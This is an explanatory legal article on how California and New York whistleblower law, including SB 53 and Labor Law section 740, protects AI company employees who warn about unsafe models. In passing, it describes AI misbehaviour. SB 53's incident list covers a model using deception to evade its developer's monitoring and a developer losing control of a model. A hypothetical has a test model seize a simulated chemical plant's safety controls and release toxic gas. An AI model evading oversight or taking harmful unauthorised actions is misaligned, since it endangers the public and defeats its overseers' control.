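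Software can create workplace hazards too. If a scheduling system sets a pace that injures warehouse staff, they can complain of an unsafe work practice. A chatbot that harms its users doesn't usually make the developer's office unsafe, and neither does a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A blackout would harm the developer's employees only as members of the public.

Employees who look after AI systems in public places may have workplace-safety claims that office staff at the same company lack. According to Transdev's *Autonomous transportation*, Transdev Alternative Services operates robotaxi fleets for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that Transdev fired a roadside assistance specialist for driverless cars after he told his supervisor about a dangerous street takeover, in which a crowd blocks a road to perform car stunts. In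 June 2026, a federal court in California refused to end his whistleblower and public-policy claims before trial. It found real disputes over whether his report was protected and whether the company's reasons for firing him were genuine. He hasn't won, and the danger he reported came from the street rather than the software.

A related provision, section 6311, protects employees who refuse work that would violate the Labor Code or a safety rule and create "a real and apparent hazard" to them or their coworkers, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. For example, a technician could refuse a manager's order to enter a robot's enclosure after someone had removed a required safety guard. The section would not protect a researcher who refused to release a chatbot that endangered only people outside the company.

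Section 6310 has no 90-day presumption of its own. The technician could try to get one by also pleading section 98.6, arguing that a safety complaint exercises rights under the Labor Code. Smallwood-Cuevas described her bill as applying to "any protected activity under the Labor Code", which supports that argument.

### The public-policy tort

In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that an employee fired in violation of fundamental public policy can recover tort damages. Tameny's case involved an order to break the antitrust laws. The court drew on a 1959 decision involving perjury.

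Later decisions sorted most of these claims into four groups, in which the employee refused to break a statute, performed a legal duty, exercised a legal right, or reported a violation for the public's benefit. The policy must also come from a constitution, a statute or, in some cases, a regulation. It must have existed at the time of the firing, so an engineer fired in 2024 can't rely on SB 53. And it must protect the public, not just the employer. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee had warned management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement, and the court rejected his tort claim because only the company had an interest in knowing.

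The closest match for a warning about an unsafe AI product is the California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998). Richard Green had worked since 1968 as a quality-control inspector at Ralee, which made fuselage and wing parts for companies such as Boeing and Northrop. He alleged that from 1990 Ralee shipped parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but never to the government. Ralee changed its practice for Northrop's parts but, by his account, not for Boeing's, so he began photocopying inspection reports. In March 1991 the company closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him. It kept several other night-shift inspectors, some of them less experienced.

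Section 1102.5 did not help Green because at that time it protected only reports to public agencies, a limit the tort did not have. Ralee argued that even if it had fired him for complaining, it had violated no policy found in a statute or constitution. By five votes to two, the court disagreed and let the case continue. Federal regulations required aircraft makers to have inspection systems that covered their suppliers' parts, and the court held that safety regulations could express fundamental public policy when they carried out an important statute. It did not decide whether Green's allegations were true.

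Several parts of the decision would help someone in Green's position at an AI company. He needed only "reasonably based suspicions" that Ralee had broken the law, not proof. He didn't have to cite a regulation when he complained, because telling the company that it was shipping defective parts for passenger aircraft gave it adequate notice that public safety was at stake. The court also let him rely on a federal law that contained no protection against retaliation.

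Ralee objected that the inspection regulations bound Boeing and not its suppliers. The court answered that a supplier could still violate the policy behind the regulations by shipping bad parts. An engineer might use this reasoning if her company sold a carmaker a vision model that had failed its tests and safety regulations applied to the finished car. In dissent, Justice Marvin Baxter complained that employers would have to learn the regulations governing every company they did business with. His objection has some force for AI developers, whose models may end up in hospitals, banks and cars.

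An AI company would cite *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), in which the court refused to apply the policy against age discrimination to a small employer that the legislature had exempted. A company too small for SB 53 could argue that lawmakers deliberately excluded it too, whereas they hadn't deliberately excluded Ralee. That argument seems right if an employee relies only on SB 53's duties, but it wouldn't defeat a claim based on another law that applies to the company.

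The biggest difference between Green and many AI employees is that he could cite detailed safety regulations. The court praised the general policy of protecting lives and property, but it still looked for a law to support his claim. In an earlier case, *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), it had rejected a vague reference to federal alcohol, tobacco and firearms laws, and held that the tort doesn't enforce an employer's internal policies. *Turner* will count against an employee who reports that her company skipped a voluntary safety test. But if SB 53 requires the company to follow its published safety framework, she can argue that her case is like Green's, where the law required the inspection procedures.

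Since January 2014, when the 2013 amendment took effect, section 1102.5 has protected internal reports like Green's, so employees need the tort less often than they used to. The tort is also harder to win in some respects. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, lists among its elements a dismissal "substantially motivated" by a violation of public policy, so a demotion isn't enough and the employee must show more than a contributing factor. The tort may also fail along with the statutory claims. Veto based his on sections 1102.5 and 6310, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it together with his claims under those sections. A lawyer should therefore base the tort directly on a product-safety or consumer law where one exists.

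### Which claim fits which warning

The table assumes that an employee sends the warning to her manager and the company then fires her for it.

| Warning | Section 98.6, based on a section 1102.5 report | Section 6310 | Public-policy tort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to workers | Available; fails if she had no reasonable belief that a law was being broken | Usually the best fit; fails if the danger is only at another company's workplace or she doesn't express a safety concern | Available where a safety law or regulation applies; fails if she relies only on company policy |
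| Danger to users | Available if she reasonably believes the product breaks a law, such as a consumer-protection statute | Fails unless the product also endangers staff at work | Strongest where safety regulations cover the product, as in *Green*; fails if she cites only a general duty to protect the public |
| Unlawful output | Available for suspected discrimination; fails if she relies on a law that doesn't exist | Fails, because a biased decision about a customer isn't a workplace hazard | Available for discrimination that the law forbids; may fail if the law exempts the company |
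| False statements to investors or the public | Available if she reasonably suspects a breach of securities or consumer law | Fails unless the statement hides a danger to staff and she reports that danger | Available if the law broken protects the public; fails if only the employer's interests are at stake |
| Catastrophic risk that no law yet forbids | Fails, because she has no violation to report | Fails unless the work itself endangers staff | Fails, because no statute or regulation supplies the policy |

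## California's protection for frontier AI staff since January 2026

An employee who warns of a catastrophic risk that violates no law will usually lose a claim under section 1102.5, section 98.6 or the public-policy tort. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives some of these employees a separate claim. Most of the Act adds rules for AI developers to the Business and Professions Code, but its whistleblower provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code and took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the full text.

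### Which companies the Act covers

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones have to run an anonymous reporting channel.

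Outsiders can find it hard to tell which companies qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is almost a year old, and Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press had already described Anthropic as subject to the Act. If a company disputed its status, a fired employee would have to prove how much computation the company had used, probably from the company's own records.

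A company that trains only smaller models isn't a frontier developer, however dangerous its products are. But once a company qualifies, its staff can also report dangers from its smaller models, because the whistleblower provisions apply to any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

### Which employees it covers

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

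- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

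This list determines who is covered, but it doesn't limit what they can report. Section 1107.1, which bans retaliation, protects reports of danger and doesn't require that harm has already happened. Winshell's article seems to misread the list as one of reportable events, and concludes that employees mostly have no protection until someone has been hurt. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, told the newspaper he thought it covered reports "before or after" the harm.

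### What a covered employee can report

Section 1107.1, also available on FindLaw, protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has violated the Act's rules for developers. It also protects her if she reports that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the violation or danger, the same standard as in section 1102.5.

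Wiener called the protection for reporting lawful but dangerous conduct "a very bold new step". Such protection is new for California's AI companies, but Winshell points out that federal laws already protected safety warnings in aviation, the car industry and railroads, and that a California law protected them in health care.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way the company develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model will contribute materially to one of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

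- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many serious dangers. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't meet them, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. An employee who thinks a chatbot will contribute to many suicides over a year therefore has no claim under this part of the Act.

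The condition about human oversight could also exclude some warnings about cyberattacks. Suppose a researcher reports that a model could help a novice bring down a power grid. The first category covers expert help with weapons but not with cyberattacks, and LawAI reads the second as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large. The researcher's lawyer could reply that a novice who types one instruction and walks away isn't exercising meaningful oversight. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, who also warned about cyberattacks by users, would need the same argument.

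The Act also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the federal exclusion, pointing out that the government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but still damaged people's health. The exclusion would apply to an employee's concern about a lawful military use of her company's model.

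An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a risk would cause this much damage. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, overstated the requirement in telling Winshell that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show it. But a jury will want to know how the employee concluded from a test result that there could be more than 50 casualties. A short estimate in the original email would help, even if it later turned out to be wrong.

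### Who can receive the report

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. Inside the company, she can report to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the U.S. Attorney General, but this should rarely matter because the latter is a federal authority. A more serious problem is that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress.

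Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports internally to any coworker with power to investigate. Under section 1107.1, that coworker must also be a covered employee, unless the coworker has authority over the person reporting. Section 1107.1 might therefore not protect an employee who warns only a company lawyer.

The list of outside recipients omits journalists, customers and independent researchers. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though frontier developers must send incident reports there. An employee can report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, but a warning about a danger that involves no violation should go to the Attorney General.

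Section 1107.1 lacks some protections that section 1102.5 has. It applies when an employer punishes someone "for disclosing" information, but doesn't mention employers who merely expect a disclosure. It also doesn't protect refusing to take part in dangerous work, and LawAI notes that it doesn't extend to family members. A researcher who refuses to run a dangerous but lawful test should therefore also report the danger.

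### The same warning from three people

A large frontier developer tests a new model on a simulated chemical plant. Nobody tells the model to attack anything, but it takes over the safety controls and releases a toxic gas. The company plans to connect the model to real plants and let it run unattended. Suppose no law forbids this. Three people each email the head of safety: "If it does this at a real plant, hundreds of people could die. We shouldn't connect it." The company gets rid of all three.

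The first is a **risk evaluator** who ran the test. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. She has described a single incident in which a model, without human oversight, could kill more than 50 people. The head of safety has authority to correct the problem, and the test gives the evaluator a basis for her belief. The company might argue that a simulation shows little about real plants, but she has a good case that section 1107.1 protects her email.

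The second is a product engineer who designs the screens customers will use. He gives the same warning, but managing the risk isn't part of his job, so section 1107.1 probably doesn't protect him. Section 1102.5 doesn't help either because he hasn't reported a violation. He might qualify as a covered employee if he also controlled what the model could access or took shifts responding to safety incidents.

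The engineer would have a better claim if he had added that the company's published safety framework promised an outside review before any such use, and that no review had taken place. That would be a report of a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves his right to make one under section 1102.5. He could also cite a missed deadline, since the Act requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to use, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

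The third is a self-employed **contractor** the company hired to look for dangerous behaviour in the model. He may understand the danger as well as the evaluator does, but both California statutes protect only employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that he is really an employee. Otherwise he would be better off under New York's section 740, which covers some independent contractors.

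### The dispute over covered employees

Earlier proposals would have protected more people. SB 1047, an AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. In June 2025, an expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. An analysis from the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of SB 53 also covered the employees and contractors of large developers. According to Winshell, lawmakers restricted the protection to employees in risk jobs between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Wiener later said he couldn't recall the details.

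The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group that had backed an early draft, called the change concerning. Luskin objects that the definition leaves out consultants, outside auditors and most of the company's own staff. These people may be the first to see a danger. For instance, an engineer who connects a model to a customer's systems may learn of a fault that the safety team never tested for.

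Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limit to Winshell. He said that if the law protected too many people, more would use it unfairly, and that the companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity. LawAI also sees an advantage in the limit because people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

The argument about trade secrets is weak because section 1107.1 protects only reports to public authorities and to people inside the company. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a competitor couldn't obtain them that way. The argument about informed reports is better, but the requirement of a reasonable belief already deals with much of the problem, since an engineer who had only heard rumours about a test would have trouble meeting it. The limit does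 make it easier for a company to get a weak claim dismissed before it has to hand over documents about its models.

Courts may read the definition more broadly than its critics fear. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, and that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or only the safety team. An employee can cite the Act's instruction to construe it liberally, though the company can reply that lawmakers deliberately removed broader language.

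The company's own paperwork may help show whether an employee is covered. A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and giving an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. A company that sent an employee the yearly notice would have difficulty arguing later that the employee wasn't covered. An employee who didn't receive one could still use job descriptions and records of their actual work to show coverage.

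### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must have "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

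A middle manager therefore can't lawfully keep a warning from the board. However, the Act doesn't explain what makes a process reasonable, and LawAI worries that a company might put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the process. The Act also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if the report concerns a test result that only a few people saw.

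An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that she could therefore make a proper anonymous report and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company discovered her identity and fired her. Anonymity can also make a later suit harder, because she would have to show that the company knew or suspected the report was hers.

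### Suing under section 1107.1

The burden of proof is the same as for a section 1102.5 claim, both for the employee and for a company that raises a same-decision defence.

The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one requiring the company to take her back. She must show reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

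The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin criticises section 1107.1 for not mentioning back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and she expects the omission to cause further litigation. Because the Act lets employees combine its remedies with those of other state laws, a lawyer would probably add a public-policy tort claim. SB 53 may itself provide the public policy needed for that claim, since it forbids companies to punish employees for these warnings.

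A covered employee may also be able to use section 98.6 and its 90-day presumption of retaliation, but this is less clear. Section 98.6 protects conduct described in Chapter 5 of the same part of the Labor Code, but Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) shows that SB 53's provisions are in a separate Chapter 5.1. The reference to Chapter 5 therefore doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. She could instead rely on section 98.6's protection for exercising "any rights" under the Labor Code, which would plausibly include rights under section 1107.1. No court appears to have decided the point. If she also reported a violation of law, she can avoid the problem by basing the section 98.6 claim on section 1102.5.

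As of December 2026, no suit under section 1107.1 had been reported. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. From January 2027, the state Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The first publication should give the first official indication of how much these employees use the law.

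### Federal preemption

SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the U.S. Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws. The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but it could lead to a court ruling against the law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

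In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

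As of December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden the whistleblower provisions, and California was planning to add to SB 53. A November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting. If lawmakers adopt them, employees who don't work on risk will be able to report violations of more rules under section 1102.5.

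If Congress passed the House draft's wording, courts would have to decide whether a ban on retaliation targets the development of AI models. A company would argue that it does, because section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers. An employee would answer that the section regulates how developers treat their staff, not how they build models. She could add that the Act is severable, so section 1107.1 could survive even if federal law overrode the rules on frameworks and incident reports.

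Section 1102.5 would be much safer because it applies to every industry, but employees relying on it might no longer be able to cite SB 53's rules for developers. The House draft would partly replace those rules by requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so the product engineer could report a breach of those federal duties. The evaluator would lose more if section 1107.1 fell, because her warning about the chemical plant didn't allege that anyone had broken a law.

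## New York: which reports section 740 protects

California's statutes probably protect only the risk evaluator among the three people who warned about the chemical plant, but all three would have an arguable claim under section 740 of New York's Labor Law. The section applies to every industry and job, and it covers warnings of serious public danger even if nobody has broken a law. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* contains the current text.

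### Who counts as an employee

Most people who work for pay under an employer's direction are employees under section 740, and a company with a single employee is an employer. The section has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers the staff of a five-person start-up as well as those of a frontier developer. It also applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's job, so a red-teamer hired to find faults has the same protection as a designer who finds one by chance.

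Section 740 also protects former employees, because retaliation includes acts that "would adversely impact a former employee's current or future employment". For example, a researcher who resigns and warns the Attorney General about her old employer's model may have a claim against that employer if it then persuades another firm to withdraw her job offer. Retaliation also includes threatening to report an employee to the immigration authorities, which could matter to AI researchers who work on visas.

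Independent contractors qualify if they are individuals who carry out work for the employer's business and don't employ anyone. The contractor who tested the chemical-plant model would qualify if he works alone, but not if he employs an assistant. If he bills through his own company, the developer could argue that it hired a company, not an individual. Unpaid advisers probably aren't covered.

Someone who works for an outside testing firm may have less protection than a freelancer. Section 740 covers reports about "an activity, policy or practice of the employer". If an employee tells a regulator that a client's model is dangerous, and the firm fires him to keep the client, the firm can argue that he reported the client's activity, not its own. California's section 1102.5 doesn't have this limit.

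### Three protected acts

Section 740 forbids an employer to punish an employee for any of the following:

- disclosing an activity, policy or practice of the employer to a supervisor or a public body, or threatening to do so;
- giving information or testimony to a public body that is investigating it;
- objecting to it or refusing to take part in it.

In each case, the employee must reasonably believe that the activity breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

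New York protects refusals more strongly than California does. Section 1102.5 appears to protect a refusal only if the activity would actually have broken the law, and SB 53 doesn't protect refusals at all. In New York, an engineer who refuses to connect the model to a chemical plant needs only a reasonable belief that connecting it would be that dangerous. In a case from before the current wording, a head of nursing turned down a promotion because her new supervisor would have had no legal authority to supervise nurses, and by her account her employer then fired her. An appeals court let her sue, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Complaint Stated a Cause of Action Under the Whistleblower Statute* (2016).

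A "supervisor" is anyone in the company who can direct the employee's work, or who has managerial authority to correct the violation of law she complains about. The second part covers only violations, so an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law should tell her own manager as well as the head of safety.

The definition of "public body" includes agencies, courts, police and prosecutors at every level of government. It also includes Congress and state legislatures, including individual members and their staff, so a researcher could take her warning to a senator's aide, though SB 53 may not protect her if she does. Journalists, foreign regulators and independent research groups aren't public bodies.

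An employee might argue that speaking to a journalist counts as objecting, since the protection for objections doesn't name a recipient. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, because employees could then ignore the limits on who may receive a disclosure. The argument is stronger for an objection made inside the company, such as a post in a company-wide chat channel.

Section 740 protects an engineer who tells her manager that she will call the Attorney General unless the company fixes a fault. But unlike section 1102.5, it doesn't mention employees whom a company punishes merely because it expects them to report something.

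### What the 2022 amendment changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current wording in October 2021, and it took effect on January 26, 2022, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021) gives the earlier version, which protected a report only if the employer had actually broken a law and the breach endangered the public, except in cases of health care fraud.

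Suppose an engineer works on software for driverless delivery vans. She tells her manager that the vans often fail to see cyclists at dusk, and that putting them on the road would break a federal safety rule. The company fires her. The danger is real, but the rule doesn't cover vans of that type.

If the company had fired her in 2021, she would have lost, because New York's highest court had held in *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014) that an employee had to prove an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief in one. If the company fired her today, her mistake about the rule wouldn't matter as long as it was reasonable. She could also base her case on the danger to cyclists alone.

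The table shows how the result changes with the facts.

| The engineer's situation | Fired before January 26, 2022 | Fired since then |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real, but she was wrong about the rule | No claim | Protected if she reasonably believed in either the danger or the violation |
| The company broke a rule, but the breach endangered nobody | No claim | Protected if she reasonably believed it was a violation |
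| She was a freelancer | No claim | Protected if she worked as an individual and employed nobody |
| She went straight to a regulator | No claim | Protected if she first made a good-faith effort to notify the company, or if an exception applies |

The New York County Supreme Court, a trial court, examined the purpose of these changes in *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025). Justice Paul Goetz found from the legislative record that lawmakers wanted to protect people who reported offences that don't directly threaten public health, such as tax evasion. They also wanted to protect employees who reasonably believed there was a violation but couldn't prove it. Goetz concluded that an employee can now rely on either a violation or a danger. He noted that a federal court had already read the statute the same way, but he knew of no earlier New York state decision analysing the new wording.

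### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 740 defines "law" to include federal, state and local statutes and regulations, executive orders, and the rulings of courts and agencies. An engineer could therefore report that her company was ignoring a court order to preserve its test records. The definition isn't limited to New York statutes, so an employee in Manhattan could argue that a breach of California's SB 53 counts.

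A company's own policies don't count as a "law, rule or regulation" under section 740. Justice Goetz applied this rule in March 2026 in *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County). Hamdan Azhar, who worked at the investment company BlackRock, alleges that it gave a contract to a firm called Rightpoint, which had neither the best initial score nor the lowest bid. He alleges that he later learned that the husband of a supervisor who ran the selection was a managing director at Rightpoint. Azhar says he told another supervisor that this was an illegal conflict of interest, and refused to support extending the contract. BlackRock fired him a week later, citing a complaint from Rightpoint about his behaviour in a meeting.

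BlackRock argued that Azhar had complained only about a breach of its principles. Goetz agreed that such a complaint wouldn't be enough, but he let this part of the case continue because an employee at a financial institution could well believe that hiding the relationship broke financial law. He dismissed the part about a report of anti-Muslim discrimination because Azhar had given no details of what happened to his colleagues.

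AI companies publish many principles and voluntary safety commitments, but an employee who complains only that a launch violates them faces the problem BlackRock identified. Azhar could overcome it because finance is heavily regulated. An AI employee usually has fewer rules to cite, so naming one in the report would help. *Webb-Weber* doesn't require her to name a law in her lawsuit, but she must identify what the company did. If she reported that a model was "unsafe" and can't describe the test or the fault, her claim could fail for the same reason as Azhar's discrimination claim.

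Another trial court allowed a claim in *Ophir v. Koneksa Health* in May 2026. The company had fired an employee less than a month after he complained that a colleague spiked a woman's drink at a company event. The court held that he had reasonably believed several laws were broken, including those on sexual assault and battery, according to Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026). The ruling is generous to the employee because spiking a drink isn't obviously an activity "of the employer".

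An AI company would argue against the same generous reading if an employee reported what customers were doing with its model. A tester who finds that hiring software marks down older applicants should therefore describe the company's decision to sell the software, not just her suspicion that customers are breaking the law by using it.

Both courts were deciding whether the cases could go forward, so they assumed the allegations were true. At that stage, neither man had to prove that his report led to his firing.

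### Reports of danger when nobody has broken a law

The amended statute covers reports of illegal or dangerous conduct, which makes it especially useful for AI warnings. An employee can be wrong about the law, or not mention it, and still have a claim if she reasonably believes that the company's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. A product manager who learns that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers advice on methods, for example, doesn't have to work out whether this violates a consumer-protection statute.

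The danger doesn't have to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 740 could cover a researcher who warned that a chatbot would contribute to separate deaths over a year, or that a human attacker could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. But unlike SB 53, section 740 doesn't cover warnings of danger only to property, even if the damage would exceed $1 billion.

Courts have read the words "substantial and specific" strictly. Nicole Cueto complained in January 2024 that her manager had a persistent cough and was working unmasked near colleagues. Her employer fired her 15 days later. The judge, Goetz, dismissed her case. He didn't accept that she could reasonably have thought her employer was breaking the law, because the state's COVID-19 emergency orders had expired in 2021 and public health guidelines aren't laws. He also found the danger too speculative, and saw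 no sign that lawmakers had meant to expand what counts as a danger to the public.

Goetz relied on decisions about the old wording, one requiring "more than mere speculation" and another "a certain quantum of dangerous activity". Courts have also generally looked for a danger to the public at large. In 2023, an appeals court held that an assault by a coworker didn't qualify. An engineer who thinks a robot might injure her colleagues would therefore do better to report a breach of workplace-safety law.

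The main decision on the other side is *Lawlor v. Wymbs* (2023). Lawlor had objected that the company let a non-employee come in without a mask or social distancing. The appeals court let the claim proceed because this happened early in the pandemic, before vaccines, and noted that the virus could spread to the employees' families and anyone else they met. It was enough that the virus was known to be deadly and that the company's practice gave it a way to spread, so Lawlor didn't have to say who would fall ill or when.

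Cueto might have had a good argument on appeal. The test under the statute is now what the employee reasonably believed about the danger, but Goetz skipped that question and considered whether the danger itself was speculative. An employer would answer that a belief based on speculation isn't reasonable, and in many cases the two tests would give the same result. They could differ when an expert reasonably draws an alarming conclusion from incomplete evidence, which is common in AI safety. *Cueto* is an unpublished trial-court decision, so other judges don't have to follow it.

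### Warnings about a future model

None of these cases involved an AI safety warning, so it is uncertain how a New York court would treat one. Warnings about models that don't exist yet will be the hardest to judge, because those models can't hurt anyone yet and the employer will say that any prediction about them is speculation.

The employee's best reply is to point to something the company is already doing, because section 740 covers an activity, policy or practice that "poses" a danger, in the present tense. A danger is a risk of later harm, so a training run or a plan to release a model could pose one today. A bill, BillTrack50's *NY A07743* (2025), would protect reports of improper business activity that "has or will occur". That would help employees who report planned misconduct, but the bill was still in committee in January 2026.

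Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six months, and a researcher emails her manager: "Systems like this could wipe out humanity one day. We should stop building them." The danger she describes is enormous, but her email doesn't identify anything about this model that would cause it, and a court that follows *Cueto* would almost certainly call her concern speculative.

She would have a much stronger claim if she wrote: "The half-trained version talked three people with no lab experience through most of the steps for making a toxin. We've cancelled work on the filter that was supposed to block this, and we're still releasing in March." This resembles *Lawlor* because the company's plan would expose the public to a known hazard. The company could argue that it might still add a filter before March, but the email describes the plan as it stood when she wrote it.

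A forecast based on a trend is harder to classify. She might write: "Each version has been better than the last at breaking into computers. If that continues, the next one will be able to shut down hospital networks on its own." The company would argue that the trend might not continue, and she would reply that it has held for several versions. The company's own documents could settle the dispute. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. If the company has also forecast internally that its next model will reach the level it defines as dangerous, it will struggle to dismiss her email as speculation. Without such documents, a judge could reasonably decide either way.

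### Telling the employer before going to a public body

New York, unlike California, requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the problem and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct it before she goes to a government agency. Otherwise, she can lose her protection for the disclosure to the agency. The statute doesn't define a reasonable opportunity, but it should presumably be shorter if the company is about to release the model.

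She doesn't have to notify the company first if any of these exceptions applies:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else;
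- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the activity and won't correct it.

The exception for supervisors who already know will probably be the most useful at AI companies, where managers have often seen the same test results as the person complaining. The exception for minors fits a report about a chatbot that talks to teenagers about suicide. An employee could rely on the exception for concealment if her manager had already deleted logs from an earlier test.

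Relying on the imminent danger exception would be riskier. It requires that there "is" such a danger and doesn't mention the employee's belief, so a company could argue that she has to prove the danger was real, even though a reasonable belief is enough for the rest of her claim. Unless she fears concealment or violence, it is safer to send her manager a short email before contacting the agency.

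The duty to notify the employer applies only to the first of the three protected acts. An employee who gives information to a public body that is already investigating the activity doesn't have to tell her employer first. So an OpenAI employee in New York could apparently answer questions from California's investigators about the Hugging Face break-in without first notifying OpenAI.

### The RAISE Act

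New York also has a law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it doesn't protect employees from retaliation. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, would have barred large developers from punishing employees who warned the company or the Attorney General of a risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain uses or actions of a model. Employees would have been protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the risk was unreasonable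 or substantial, even if the company was obeying the law. The protection would also have covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

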